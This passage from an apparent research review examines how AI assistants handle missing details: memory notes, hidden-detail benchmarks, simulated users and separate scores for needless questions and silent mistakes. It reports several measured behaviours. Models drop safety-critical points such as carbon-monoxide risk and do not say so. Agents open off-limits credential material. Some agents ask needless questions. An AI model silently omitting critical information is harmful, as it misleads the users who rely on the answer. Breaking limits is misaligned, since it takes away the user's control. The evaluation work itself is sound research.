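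The 41.1% figure for refining may not be a share of all users. Kang, Condiff and colleagues, whose abstract appears in the conference programme *Paper Session 8* (RecSys, 2017), sorted follow-up queries into refining, reformulating and starting over. Jannach and colleagues give 36.4% for starting over, which would leave 22.5% for reformulating if the three add up to 100%. In that case, the figures would describe only people who made a second query, and a smaller share of all users would have refined their request. A refinement also doesn't show whether the user had left the detail out, thought of it on seeing the results, or was making do with a poor list.

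### Which questions to ask

When a recommender chooses which attributes to ask about, the question that narrows the options fastest isn't always one the user cares about. Lin and Wang (2022), in *Towards Fair Conversational Recommender Systems*, argue that systems ask everyone about the same few attributes. For example, a system may ask every user how long a film should be because the answer shortens the list quickly, even though many people have no view on length. Lin and Wang don't measure how common this is; their data concern a different bias, towards popular items. Thompson and colleagues had already avoided ranking questions by how much they narrow the search, because a question about parking would then score highly before the user had settled on a cuisine.

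The usual research set-up hides indifference because, as Lin and Wang describe it, researchers assume that a user who is asked about an attribute will state a preference. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents a system in which users see some films and say whether they would prefer funnier or less funny ones. A user who doesn't mind has to pick one anyway, and the system treats the answer as evidence of a preference. The system allows for some randomness in people's answers, which reduces the error, but a "don't mind" option would let users report their indifference directly.

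Another choice is whether to ask about attributes or have people compare items. In *When and How to Ask* (July 2026), Xia, Zhang and Wang showed 328 people eight scripted conversations, ranging from vague wishes to precise ones, and had them choose the system's next reply. When the wishes were vague, most people preferred questions about attributes, such as "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?" As the wishes became more precise, more people preferred to compare particular items, and by the later stages a majority did. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in every situation, and 25% thought item questions were.

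This may not conflict with the work of Kim and colleagues, whose simulated users couldn't answer questions about vague wishes and did better with concrete options. People can usually say what films they enjoy because they have seen many, but few could describe the tone of an essay that doesn't exist yet. Xia and colleagues' participants were also judging someone else's conversation, so they showed which question seemed reasonable, not which one they could have answered.

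Xia and colleagues had three annotators judge turns from recorded conversations about films. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.53 on what kind of question suited a turn but only 0.24 on whether the turn needed a question at all. For a system that learns from them, such labels are a much less reliable guide to whether to ask a question than to what kind to ask.

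### Remembered preferences

Assistants with memory now work similarly to the Place Advisor, but they store what they learn about a user as sentences instead of weights and read these notes before later conversations. A note such as "Prefers short, simple answers" doesn't show how strong the preference is or which tasks it covers, so the assistant may apply it to a question the user didn't have in mind.

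Cahyono's tests showed that this note can lead models to make personal choices for the user. In November 2026, Cahyono also measured what the note leads them to leave out. Each of 100 everyday questions came with stored facts that created a risk the question didn't mention. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. Two other models checked each answer for two or three critical points, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. The table shows the share of answers that both models found to be missing at least one point.

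| Model | No stored preference | "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the note in place, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers, depending on the model, gave no sign that anything was missing.

A preference about length doesn't imply indifference to content. In a weighted sum, the note would raise the weight on brevity and leave the weight on safety unchanged, but the models behaved as if it had also lowered the weight on safety. Shorter answers have less room, and Cahyono found that length accounted for most of the effect. Across several kinds of note about the user, answers missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than answers without the note, but only 3 points more often than answers of the same length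 without it. Length alone doesn't determine what a model cuts, though. With the note, Gemini's typical answer shrank from 482 words to 38, and one 23-word answer included advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors but didn't mention carbon monoxide, although there was room for it.

Models also write such notes themselves. In another test, the user mentioned during an unrelated chat, such as one about a parking form, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna recorded this as a general trait: the user "gets anxious easily". As with the notebooks, the observation had several explanations, and the models stored only one. Four of the five models later missed critical points 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did without notes from an earlier chat. But when Cahyono compared this with the same chat without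 the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder test, in which the stored notes described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction to keep critical information and admit any omissions. With it, the models disclosed most gaps but still left many unfilled. Gemini's rate of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%, and DeepSeek's from 47% to 31%. The second remedy, in which the model listed the essential points before it saw the notes and then wrote a short answer that included them, worked better. It reduced the rate to 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek.

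These tests used five inexpensive models, and the only person who reviewed the questions was not an expert in their subjects. It is also unclear how often the omissions would hurt anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were hardly worse with the notes than without them, but it could use its own knowledge to fill gaps that many people could not.

An assistant could work in the same order on the flyer. If the volunteer once asked for less text on a poster, the assistant should first list what a bake sale flyer needs, including the hall, the date and the allergen notice, and only then decide which words to cut.

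## Tests that remove details from requests

Hidden-detail tests show how an assistant handles a single request when it has no history of the user's choices to learn from. For example, researchers might take a complete request for a flyer that names the main hall and delete the name. The assistant passes only if the finished flyer still shows the right hall, whether it looks the hall up, guesses it or asks. One advantage over conversations with real people is that the researchers know exactly what is missing from the request.

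### Making a request incomplete

*LHAW*, which the data company Scale AI published in February 2026, automates this procedure for long tasks such as repairing software or processing office files. First, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) splits a complete request into segments and gives each one two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two scores combine into a priority:

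priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The flyer's details might score as follows, if the hall booking is in a calendar that the assistant can open.

| Detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's name | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The hall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A4 paper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The background colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper size gets a low priority because anyone could guess that the volunteer needs A4. The colour gets the same priority because the volunteer doesn't mind what it is, even though nobody could guess it. The procedure favours segments with a high priority, so it tends to leave both kinds of detail out of the test.

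Next, the model rewrites the request without the chosen segment, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a vague term such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". The published test deletes one or two segments at a time. In one office task, the complete request is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and centre the values in their cells. With both details deleted, it becomes "Change the background color of top-header cells" and "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". The first instruction could easily come from someone who doesn't mind which colour the agent picks. The second makes so little sense that the deletion is obvious, a clue that real users rarely leave. The generic version uses "an appropriate color", which most people would read as leaving the choice to the agent.

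Finally, agents attempt each shortened request several times, and the results determine its class:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds and ends in the same way.

Some deletions produce a request that is complete but different. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find all users aged 18–34 leaves a request to find all users. Every run then returns the whole list and fails, because the checker still accepts only the users aged 18–34. To catch such cases, *LHAW* has a language model review requests on which all runs failed in the same way. If the model finds that the runs reached the same answer and that this answer fulfils the shortened request, *LHAW* labels the request a new task and drops it.

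Of 233 shortened office requests, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final test has 285 requests adapted from three existing collections of tasks. Of those requests, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Scale AI's researchers aimed for a particular mix, so these totals don't indicate how often a real omission is harmless.

### What a missing detail costs

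The researchers chose tasks that agents could get at least halfway through when given the full request. They then ran agents on the shortened requests with and without a simulated user. GPT-4.1, given the full request, played this user and supplied the missing details when an agent asked for them. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded, averaged over four or five models from late 2025.

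| Type of task | Complete request | Detail removed | Detail removed, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

In the tool tasks, nearly all of the benefit of access to the user came from outcome-critical requests, where success rose from about 10% to just over 60%. On benign requests, agents succeeded 94% of the time with or without access.

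These classes depend on the agent as well as the request. In code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical requests without a user to ask, while GPT-5.2 solved none, even though the requests and what their authors cared about were the same for both models. "Outcome-critical" therefore means that the agents used for sorting couldn't complete the task without the missing detail, though an agent that guesses better might.

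An ambiguous detail usually does less damage than a missing one. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and scheduling meetings. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that feed a model information and carry out its actions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

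| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Missing constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

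Agents mostly failed to finish when they lacked a clear goal or context. When they lacked clear constraints, they finished about as often as usual but broke the rules, and no run succeeded when the constraints were missing altogether.

That zero is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. In the complete version of a meeting task, the agent must not open private profiles or a "validation packet" that contains credentials. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban, describes the packet simply as material for the task, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails, because the checker still applies the ban. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this version encourages agents to look at the material. The result shows that agents don't obey rules they have never seen, but it can't show that a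 more careful agent would have asked.

Some of the ambiguous goals have a similar problem. One complete request asks for the number of lines in a file, and its ambiguous version says "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." A real user who wrote that would be delegating the choice and might be happy with a good paragraph about the contents, but only the line count passes the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones. A run that stopped to ask a question counted as unfinished, which could penalise a careful model. But when Huang and colleagues estimated the results if every question had received a full answer, the average ranking of the models stayed the same.

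In research tasks, a missing detail can lead to an answer that is well supported but doesn't address what the user wanted. Wen and colleagues gave three research agents complete and shortened questions, and scored all the reports against the complete questions. When every removable detail was taken out, scores fell by 60% to 65% in one set of questions and by 26% to 53% in two others, but the reports' citations supported their claims about as often as before.

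One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the operation wasn't mentioned, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug made no difference, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. In a third question, the agent's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when the chemicals were described only as "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" instead of being named. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, but it shows that a detail in the original question is sometimes unnecessary even by the marker's own standard.

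### When agents ask

*LHAW* reports that GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and the Gemini models too few. A language model reviewed the runs in which an agent had asked at least one question. It found too many questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It found too few in 21%, 27% and 31%, respectively.

The gap in under-asking is modest, but these figures exclude runs in which the model asked no questions, where under-asking would be worst. The models differed more in how often they asked at all. On tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

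It's less clear that GPT-5.2 was wrong to ask so much. In code repair, being able to ask questions raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while no other model gained more than 4 points. In tool tasks, it gained as much as any model, but less than half as much per question as the others. The success rates don't account for the user's time. The agents' instructions also warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Given that warning, asking nearly every time is reasonable, and models would probably ask less without it.

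Agents can ask fewer questions when a user's time is scarce. In one experiment on tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was waiting to answer. It asked 124 when told that the user was a busy executive and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The model also distinguished between requests, asking 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical requests with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign requests with the busy one. So it had some sense of which details it could recover without help, but that is a different skill from knowing which details the user cares about.

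An older test comes closer to measuring that second skill. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) presented IN3, a collection of vague requests. Human annotators graded the importance of each missing detail from 1 to 3, with 3 the most important. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is at level 3 because nobody can search without it. What the user means by "best" is at level 2 because it only helps match the user's taste. Of the 350 missing details in the test set, 19% were at level 3, 72% at level 2 and 9% at level 1.

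People then talked to several models about these requests. GPT-4 asked for 75% of the missing details at level 3, 63% at level 2 and 38% at level 1. Qian and colleagues counted a higher rate as better only for the top two levels, so a model gained nothing by asking about trivial details. Few other hidden-detail tests do this. But GPT-4 had also suggested the missing details and their levels, which the annotators then adapted to their own views, so its good match with the labels may partly reflect its own influence on them. The levels also depend on the annotator's opinion of what matters, which the user may not share. For example, someone who wants any yoga class near the station has no use for a question about what "best" means.

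In the AM-BENCH runs, agents seem to have asked questions mainly when they were stuck. They asked in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5% when a constraint was missing and they could carry on without it. They also asked more often about missing goals than about ambiguous ones, even though competing readings should be easier to notice than a gap. An ambiguous goal still gives an agent something to do, whereas a message that only gives a file's location does not. Huang and colleagues estimate that if the agents' questions had been fully answered, the success rate for missing goals would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for ambiguous goals. For missing constraints, it would have reached only 3.2%.

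The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. Agents running in one called NullClaw asked in 27% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three. A model's measured rate of asking therefore depends partly on the software around it.

The research agents asked even less often. The language model that labelled their responses Ask, Assume or Unaware closely matched the researchers' hand labels on 192 responses. The table shows GPT-5.4's percentages on one of the three question sets.

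| Removed from the question | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences about the answer | 0.0 | 8.7 | 91.3 |
| Limits of scope | 1.7 | 5.2 | 93.1 |
| Technical terms | 9.5 | 10.1 | 80.4 |
| All of these | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |

The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked clarifying questions in at most 2% of cases, even when every removable detail was gone from the request. DR Tulu's public demonstration doesn't support follow-up messages, so its developers may have had little reason to train it to ask.

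"Unaware" is a harsh label for the top row. One of the original questions asks which plugins for a note-taking program can imitate another program's databases, and requests a detailed comparison of their strengths and weaknesses. The question still reads as complete without that request, so an agent that answers it directly may have reasonably concluded that the user has no special wishes about the form of the answer. Only someone who has seen the original can know that the user wanted a comparison.

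### Requirements that models meet unasked

Developers who build a product on a language model write instructions that have to work for many users and situations. Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements that such instructions might contain, 20 each for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They took some from published instructions and used a language model to generate the rest, either from possible failures or from criticisms of real outputs. For each task, they then wrote instructions that stated 10 of the 20 requirements and left out the other 10.

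Models often met requirements that nobody had stated, as the 41.1% figure showed. They did even better at guessing requirements taken from published instructions, meeting 65.2% of them almost every time. Many developers are apparently spelling out things the model would have done anyway.

But they can't count on the model continuing to do so. Yang and colleagues report that incomplete instructions are twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. Between successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% of their success rate, nearly double the share for stated ones. For example, a 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable product descriptions when the instructions didn't ask for them.

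Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either, because models follow long lists less reliably. The models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time. When instructions contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflict, as when an explanation of code has to suit beginners and also describe how the program handles errors. The model also seems to lose track of some requirements that have no obvious conflict. Newer models can probably manage longer lists, but shorter ones are still easier to follow. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements raised the average score by 3.8% and shortened the instructions by more than 40%, largely by dropping requirements that the model met by default.

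An omission can be deliberate and sensible. It can also reflect indifference, as Yang and colleagues concede, but they think it at least as likely that developers haven't noticed the behaviour they left out, because it appears only in rare situations or is hard to spot. By their formula, if a requirement applies to 20% of cases and the model violates it in half of those, a developer would have to read about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, assuming the developer recognises it on sight.

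They also mention developers who have no view about a behaviour but expect it to stay the same. This complicates the definition of indifference. A volunteer may be equally happy with blue or green flyers but still object if the second batch is a different colour from the first. An assistant that picks the colour freely the first time may therefore need to remember its choice the second time.

### Hidden details always count as wanted

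These tests all assume that the user cares about the removed detail. A model that treats every missing detail as important may therefore ask a clumsy question or misuse the answer, but it is never wrong about whether the user cares.

Suppose 100 volunteers ask for a flyer without mentioning a colour. On the earlier illustrative figures, about eight of them care, so an assistant that asks everyone which colour they want asks about 92 people a pointless question. Now suppose a researcher builds a test from 100 requests that do name a colour by deleting it. The same assistant asks about colour every time and makes 100 correct flyers. An assistant that could tell who cares would get the same result, so the test can't distinguish the two. It's like evaluating a medical test only on people who have the disease, where a test that always comes back positive looks perfect.

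The original requests aren't a reliable record of what people want, either. In the first version of the colour example, 13% of the users who named a colour didn't care about it. If a researcher deletes the colour from their requests, the checker will still require a colour that those users had no preference for.

*LHAW* has three features that might seem to answer this objection. The first is a filter for new tasks, which works only when all runs reach the same answer. It removes the request to find all users once the ages are gone. The spreadsheet request without its colour is just as complete as one from someone who doesn't mind which colour is used, but if three agents pick yellow, green and grey, it probably stays in the test and counts as outcome-critical. The test then treats varied choices as evidence that the detail was essential, although one would expect them when any choice will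 do.

In the second class, benign, agents could recover the missing detail, but it may still have mattered to the user. In one example, the complete request is for a job description for a software engineer who has just graduated, and the shortened one asks only for "a job description". Agents still wrote the right one, presumably because other parts of the task indicated the job. The detail was important, since an employer hiring a software engineer would have objected to an advertisement for an accountant.

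Running agents answers only one of two separate questions. The table shows how the flyer's details would probably be classified if the complete request had listed them all and a checker required each one.

| | Agents can work it out | Agents can't work it out |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer minds | A4 paper: benign | The sponsor's name: outcome-critical |
| The volunteer doesn't mind | A white margin: benign | A green background: outcome-critical |

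The classes separate the columns, while an assistant deciding whether to bother the volunteer also needs to separate the rows.

The third feature, the count of excessive questions, penalises some pointless asking. Under the reviewer's definition, these are questions about details that the researchers hadn't removed or that the agent could have inferred. In some tasks, the simulated user answers questions about anything other than the removed details by telling the agent to use its best judgement. This reply depends on what the researchers deleted, not on what anyone wants, even though it sounds like indifference. If the complete flyer request had also left out the allergen notice, a question about allergens would look excessive.

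The omissions that Wen and colleagues studied seem more realistic, because they were modelled on details that researchers had left out of their own questions. But those researchers shared only conversations in which the first answer hadn't satisfied them, so the collection excludes cases where someone left out a detail and was happy with the answer anyway. The sample can therefore show what kinds of details people care about but forget to include, but not what share of the details they leave out they care about.

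The annotations in Yang and colleagues' study give some indication of how much people's wishes vary. Three annotators looked at each task, and each marked up to ten requirements they found most important. A single mark was enough to keep a requirement in the study, because the researchers wanted to preserve the different priorities of people who build different products. Leaving a requirement unmarked doesn't prove indifference, since the limit of ten forced some choices. Still, a model that ignores a requirement only one annotator marked fails the check, even though it might satisfy the other two.

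The tests still catch silent mistakes well, such as leaving the sponsor off the flyer, which would also matter to the volunteer. They are poor at catching needless questions. A fixed penalty for each question only partly fixes this, because it discourages useful questions too. The same weakness affects training, since a model that practises only on requests with hidden details may learn to treat every missing detail as important.

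To detect needless questions, a test would need the same shortened request from a user who cares about the missing detail and from one who doesn't. If the request were "Change the background color of top-header cells", the first user would want sky blue, and the second would accept any colour that leaves the text readable. A simulated user could play both parts if it played the indifferent user convincingly.

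## Testing with users who have no preference

The simplest way to create an indifferent test user is to tell a language model that the user it plays has no preference. But the model may still make choices that show a preference.

### The neutrality gap

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues described a user to a language model and asked which of two options the user would choose. In one question, the options were two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one "vivid tangerine" and the other "muted pewter". Every description included an unrelated trait, such as a taste for risk, but the information about colour varied.

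| Colour preference | What the description says about colour |
|---|---|
| Unstated | Nothing |
| Stated | "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes" |
| Stated as absent | "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation" |

In each condition, the researchers switched the user from risk-seeking to cautious, changed nothing else, and measured how far the choice of phone case shifted. If p₁ is the probability of choosing tangerine for the risk-seeking user and p₂ the probability for the cautious one, the shift is

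S = |p₁ − p₂|

They averaged S over both orders of the options and counted anything above 0.15 as a failure to keep the choice stable.

An indifferent user may nearly always take the pewter case because it is on top in the drawer, so indifference doesn't require picking each colour half the time. If the model gives tangerine a 10% chance for both the risk-seeker and the cautious user, S is zero and the model passes. If it gives tangerine a 90% chance for the risk-seeker and 20% for the cautious user, S is 0.7, and the model is basing the colour on the user's taste for risk.

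A model could also score zero by ignoring the description, so Ren and colleagues checked that a taste for risk still affected decisions about risk, such as choosing between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. The taste for risk kept almost its full effect when the description said the user had no colour preference.

The main test used 477 cases held out from prompt selection and five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. When the description stated a preference, the choice shifted by more than 0.15 in 0% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the model. When it said the user had no preference, the choice shifted by that much in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The choice also shifted when the description didn't mention a preference, but that isn't an error, because nothing in the description rules out a link between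 risk and colour.

The 477 cases use only 40 different questions, but the gap also appeared on 160 new questions, where 51% to 81% of choices shifted when the user had no preference. With a stated preference, at most one comparison in 320 shifted for any model.

In 1,240 comparisons, the model's choice shifted both when the prompt didn't state the user's preference and when it said the user had none. The two shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of them. So the models associate a taste for risk with bright colours, and saying that the user has no preference doesn't remove the association. The strength of the association depends on the model and the options. When the options were equally intense reds and blues, OLMo-2-32B's choice shifted on none of 40 questions and Gemma-2-27B's on 39.

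### Accurate reports and unstable choices

When the researchers asked what the description said about the preference, instead of asking for a choice, the models usually reported the user's indifference correctly. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and new question, the model gave the right report with at least 90% probability, yet its choice shifted by more than 0.15. A researcher who checks a simulated user by asking whether it has a preference could easily miss this shift.

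The same weakness can distort a simulated study. Ren and colleagues had the five models choose between two investment funds, and told them that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, a taste for risk raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points. After the researchers swapped the colours, the increase was only 69.5 points. The 25.5-point difference is an average, with large effects in three models and almost none in the other two. The models could tell which fund was riskier 99% of the time, so confusion about the funds doesn't explain the difference.

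To find the cause, the researchers interfered with attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. They first blocked the link from the sentence about colour to the sentence about risk, in case the model was mixing the two as it read the description, but the average shift rose by 23%. They then blocked the link from the options and the question back to the sentence about risk, which reduced the shift by 72% to 88%. The unwanted influence therefore enters mainly when the model compares the options.

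A stated preference for muted colours pushes the model so strongly towards pewter that a taste for risk can hardly change the result, but a statement of indifference provides no such push. Blocking the link to the risk sentence isn't a practical remedy, because the model also uses it for decisions about risk. When the researchers blocked the 20% of attention components that contributed most, the average shift fell from 0.33 to 0.10, but the effect of a taste for risk on decisions about risk also fell by almost half.

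Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues reworded the statement of indifference, told models to keep unrelated preferences fixed and added detailed life stories. With the life stories, 40.5% to 71.1% of cases still shifted. Telling the model to favour an ordinary option worked better, but that instruction gives the user a preference.

It is unclear how large the gap is in the strongest current models. The researchers also tested eight models available through online services, including GPT-5.5, but mostly without comparing stated preferences with stated indifference. The study involved no people, so it can't show how indifferent people choose. People who enjoy risk and say they don't mind about colour may also choose the brighter phone case slightly more often.

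### When a simulated user invents an answer

Suppose a researcher tells a model to play an adventurous volunteer who doesn't mind what colour the flyer is. The assistant asks about the colour, and the simulated volunteer replies, "Something bright, please." The test then wrongly records that the question uncovered a preference, and it may penalise another assistant for choosing grey without asking.

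This is an inference from the phone-case experiments, which forced the model to choose, whereas a simulated user in a conversation can say that it doesn't mind. When Ren and colleagues added "indifferent" and "not enough information" as possible answers to the new questions, the average shift exceeded 0.15 in 4 of 20 combinations of model and traits, down from 13. Gemma-2-27B barely improved on the questions about bright and muted colours. OLMo-2-32B did choose "indifferent" there, but the statement about colour also reduced the effect of the user's taste for risk on its answers to 28% of the usual size, so a simulated user like that could make a useful question look pointless.

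There is a little direct evidence that simulated users invent answers in conversation. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 phone tasks, such as booking a restaurant. The agents could read a record of the user's past activity and ask a simulated user questions. The researchers checked 89 of the simulated user's replies by hand and found 86 sound. In two of the other three, the simulated user gave an answer that its description didn't support. Both came from tasks where the agent didn't need to ask anything, so the simulated user had to improvise.

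Some test designers try to control what a simulated user says about such details, with different results:

- In the kitchen test used by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a user who is flexible picks an option arbitrarily but must also tell the robot that they are flexible. The robot gets an answer it can use without mistaking it for a firm preference.
- In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a user whose profile doesn't contain the answer counts as having no specific preference. This treats a gap in the profile as indifference.
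- *AcCoRD* (2026) gives its simulated shoppers and travellers some preferences that they reveal only if the agent raises that particular detail. They resemble the volunteer who would want an allergen notice but never thought of it.
- *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lists the gaps in each task and answers every question that doesn't match one with "irrelevant question". This prevents improvisation, but it also covers questions that are too broad, so the reply doesn't mean that the user is indifferent.

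A safer method would be to record beforehand what a real person said about each detail. The model playing the user would then only put the recorded answer into words. If the person had no preference about the colour, the simulated user would always say so.

### Asking people about their own work

Simulated users can also give a misleading success rate, which is another reason to test with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users were more polite and tended to give more details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri,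 Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Zhou and colleagues' participants had assigned goals, like the callers in the restaurant dialogues, so they couldn't say whether they would have minded a window seat. A sound test would need participants who will use what they ask for. The junior researchers studied by Wen and colleagues came closer to this, but their conversations don't show which of the remaining gaps the researchers didn't care about.

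Recent studies have also collected judgements about which details matter. Annotators for Yang and colleagues marked requirements as important, and those for *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) checked labels that separate the details needed to answer a question from optional ones. These judgements differ from a person's preferences about their own work. A sponsor's name is optional in the sense that an assistant can make a flyer without it, but the volunteer who promised to include it still cares whether it appears.

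One way to get the missing labels would be to show people the finished result with a single detail changed. A volunteer would see their own flyer in blue and in green, with everything else identical, and choose one of these answers:

- **"I prefer this one."** The detail matters, and the test records which version the volunteer wants.
- **"No preference."** A coin toss can decide which version goes to the printer.
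- **"You choose."** The volunteer wants someone to pick the better version, and would object to a coin toss.
- **"I can't tell."** The volunteer hasn't managed to compare the two.

The coin toss should be real, so that a volunteer who wants blue has a reason to say so. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment used a similar incentive. Researchers could also show the pair again with the positions swapped, to catch volunteers who just pick the option on the left. For volunteers who can't tell, the small-improvement test could help separate indifference from indecision.

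Researchers should ask volunteers the same question both before and after they see any version. Someone who says "no preference" at first and then insists on green probably had an unformed preference. Showing two versions side by side may also make people care about a difference they would never have noticed on a single flyer. To check for this, researchers could show some volunteers only one version and ask whether they would change anything.

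The assistant under test would receive each volunteer's original request, along with any files and earlier messages it would normally have. Without that context, it couldn't tell apart two volunteers who send the same request, even if only one of them cares about the colour.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

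### Scoring needless questions and silent mistakes

Suppose ten volunteers each ask for a flyer and leave out one detail. The table uses invented results to show how the volunteers judged the finished versions and what three assistants did. The first always asks, the second never asks, and the third asks only when it expects the answer to matter.

| Missing detail | The volunteer's judgement | Always asks | Never asks | Asks selectively |
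|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Must be the small hall | Useful question | **Wrong hall** | Useful question |
| Sponsor | Must name the bakery | Useful question | **No sponsor** | Useful question |
| Date | Must be the second Saturday | Useful question | **Wrong date** | Useful question |
| Language | Must include Welsh | Useful question | **English only** | **English only** |
| Paper size | Must be A4, like the earlier flyers on file | **Needless question** | Right | Right |
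| Colour | No preference | **Needless question** | Fine | Fine |
| Border | No preference | **Needless question** | Fine | Fine |
| Typeface | No preference | **Needless question** | Fine | **Needless question** |
| Layout | You choose | **Needless question** | Good choice | Good choice |
| Drawing | Can't tell | **Needless question** | Fine | Fine |
| **Needless questions** | | **6 of 6** | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
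| **Silent wrong choices** | | 0 of 4 | **4 of 4** | 1 of 4 |

If a test scored only the finished flyers, the assistant that always asks would get 10 out of 10, the selective one 9 and the one that never asks 6. If it scored correct decisions about whether to ask, they would get 4, 8 and 6. The second ranking depends on the mix of requests, because the assistant that never asks would come last if most of the missing details needed a question. Two separate scores show what is wrong with each assistant regardless of the mix.

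A single total also hides a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. The selective assistant's two mistakes are better than six needless questions only if leaving out the Welsh does less harm than five needless questions. That may be true for a draft, but probably isn't for 200 printed copies. With separate scores, readers can decide for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters.

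A question about something the volunteer cares about, such as the paper size, is still needless if the assistant could have found the answer itself. A wrong choice counts as silent only if the assistant didn't mention it. If the assistant had written "I've made this in English only", the test should record a stated assumption and check whether the volunteer corrected it before printing.

Several tests already use separate scores. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks about vague requests and how often it answers clear ones directly. Ning and colleagues measure recall, the share of necessary details an agent asked for, and precision, the share of its requests for information that obtained a new necessary detail. When they required the agent to look for gaps before starting, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, but its precision fell from 60% to 43%. The share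 of tasks it completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%, so a score based on results alone would have shown only an improvement.

In their review of failed tasks, they also distinguish two kinds of silent mistake. In one, the agent never noticed there was a choice to make, as when it accepted a travel app's preset dates. In the other, it noticed the gap and guessed, as when it assumed that a ride "with friends" meant at most four people and booked a car too small for five. An assistant needs to get better at spotting gaps to avoid the first kind, and at deciding when to ask to avoid the second.

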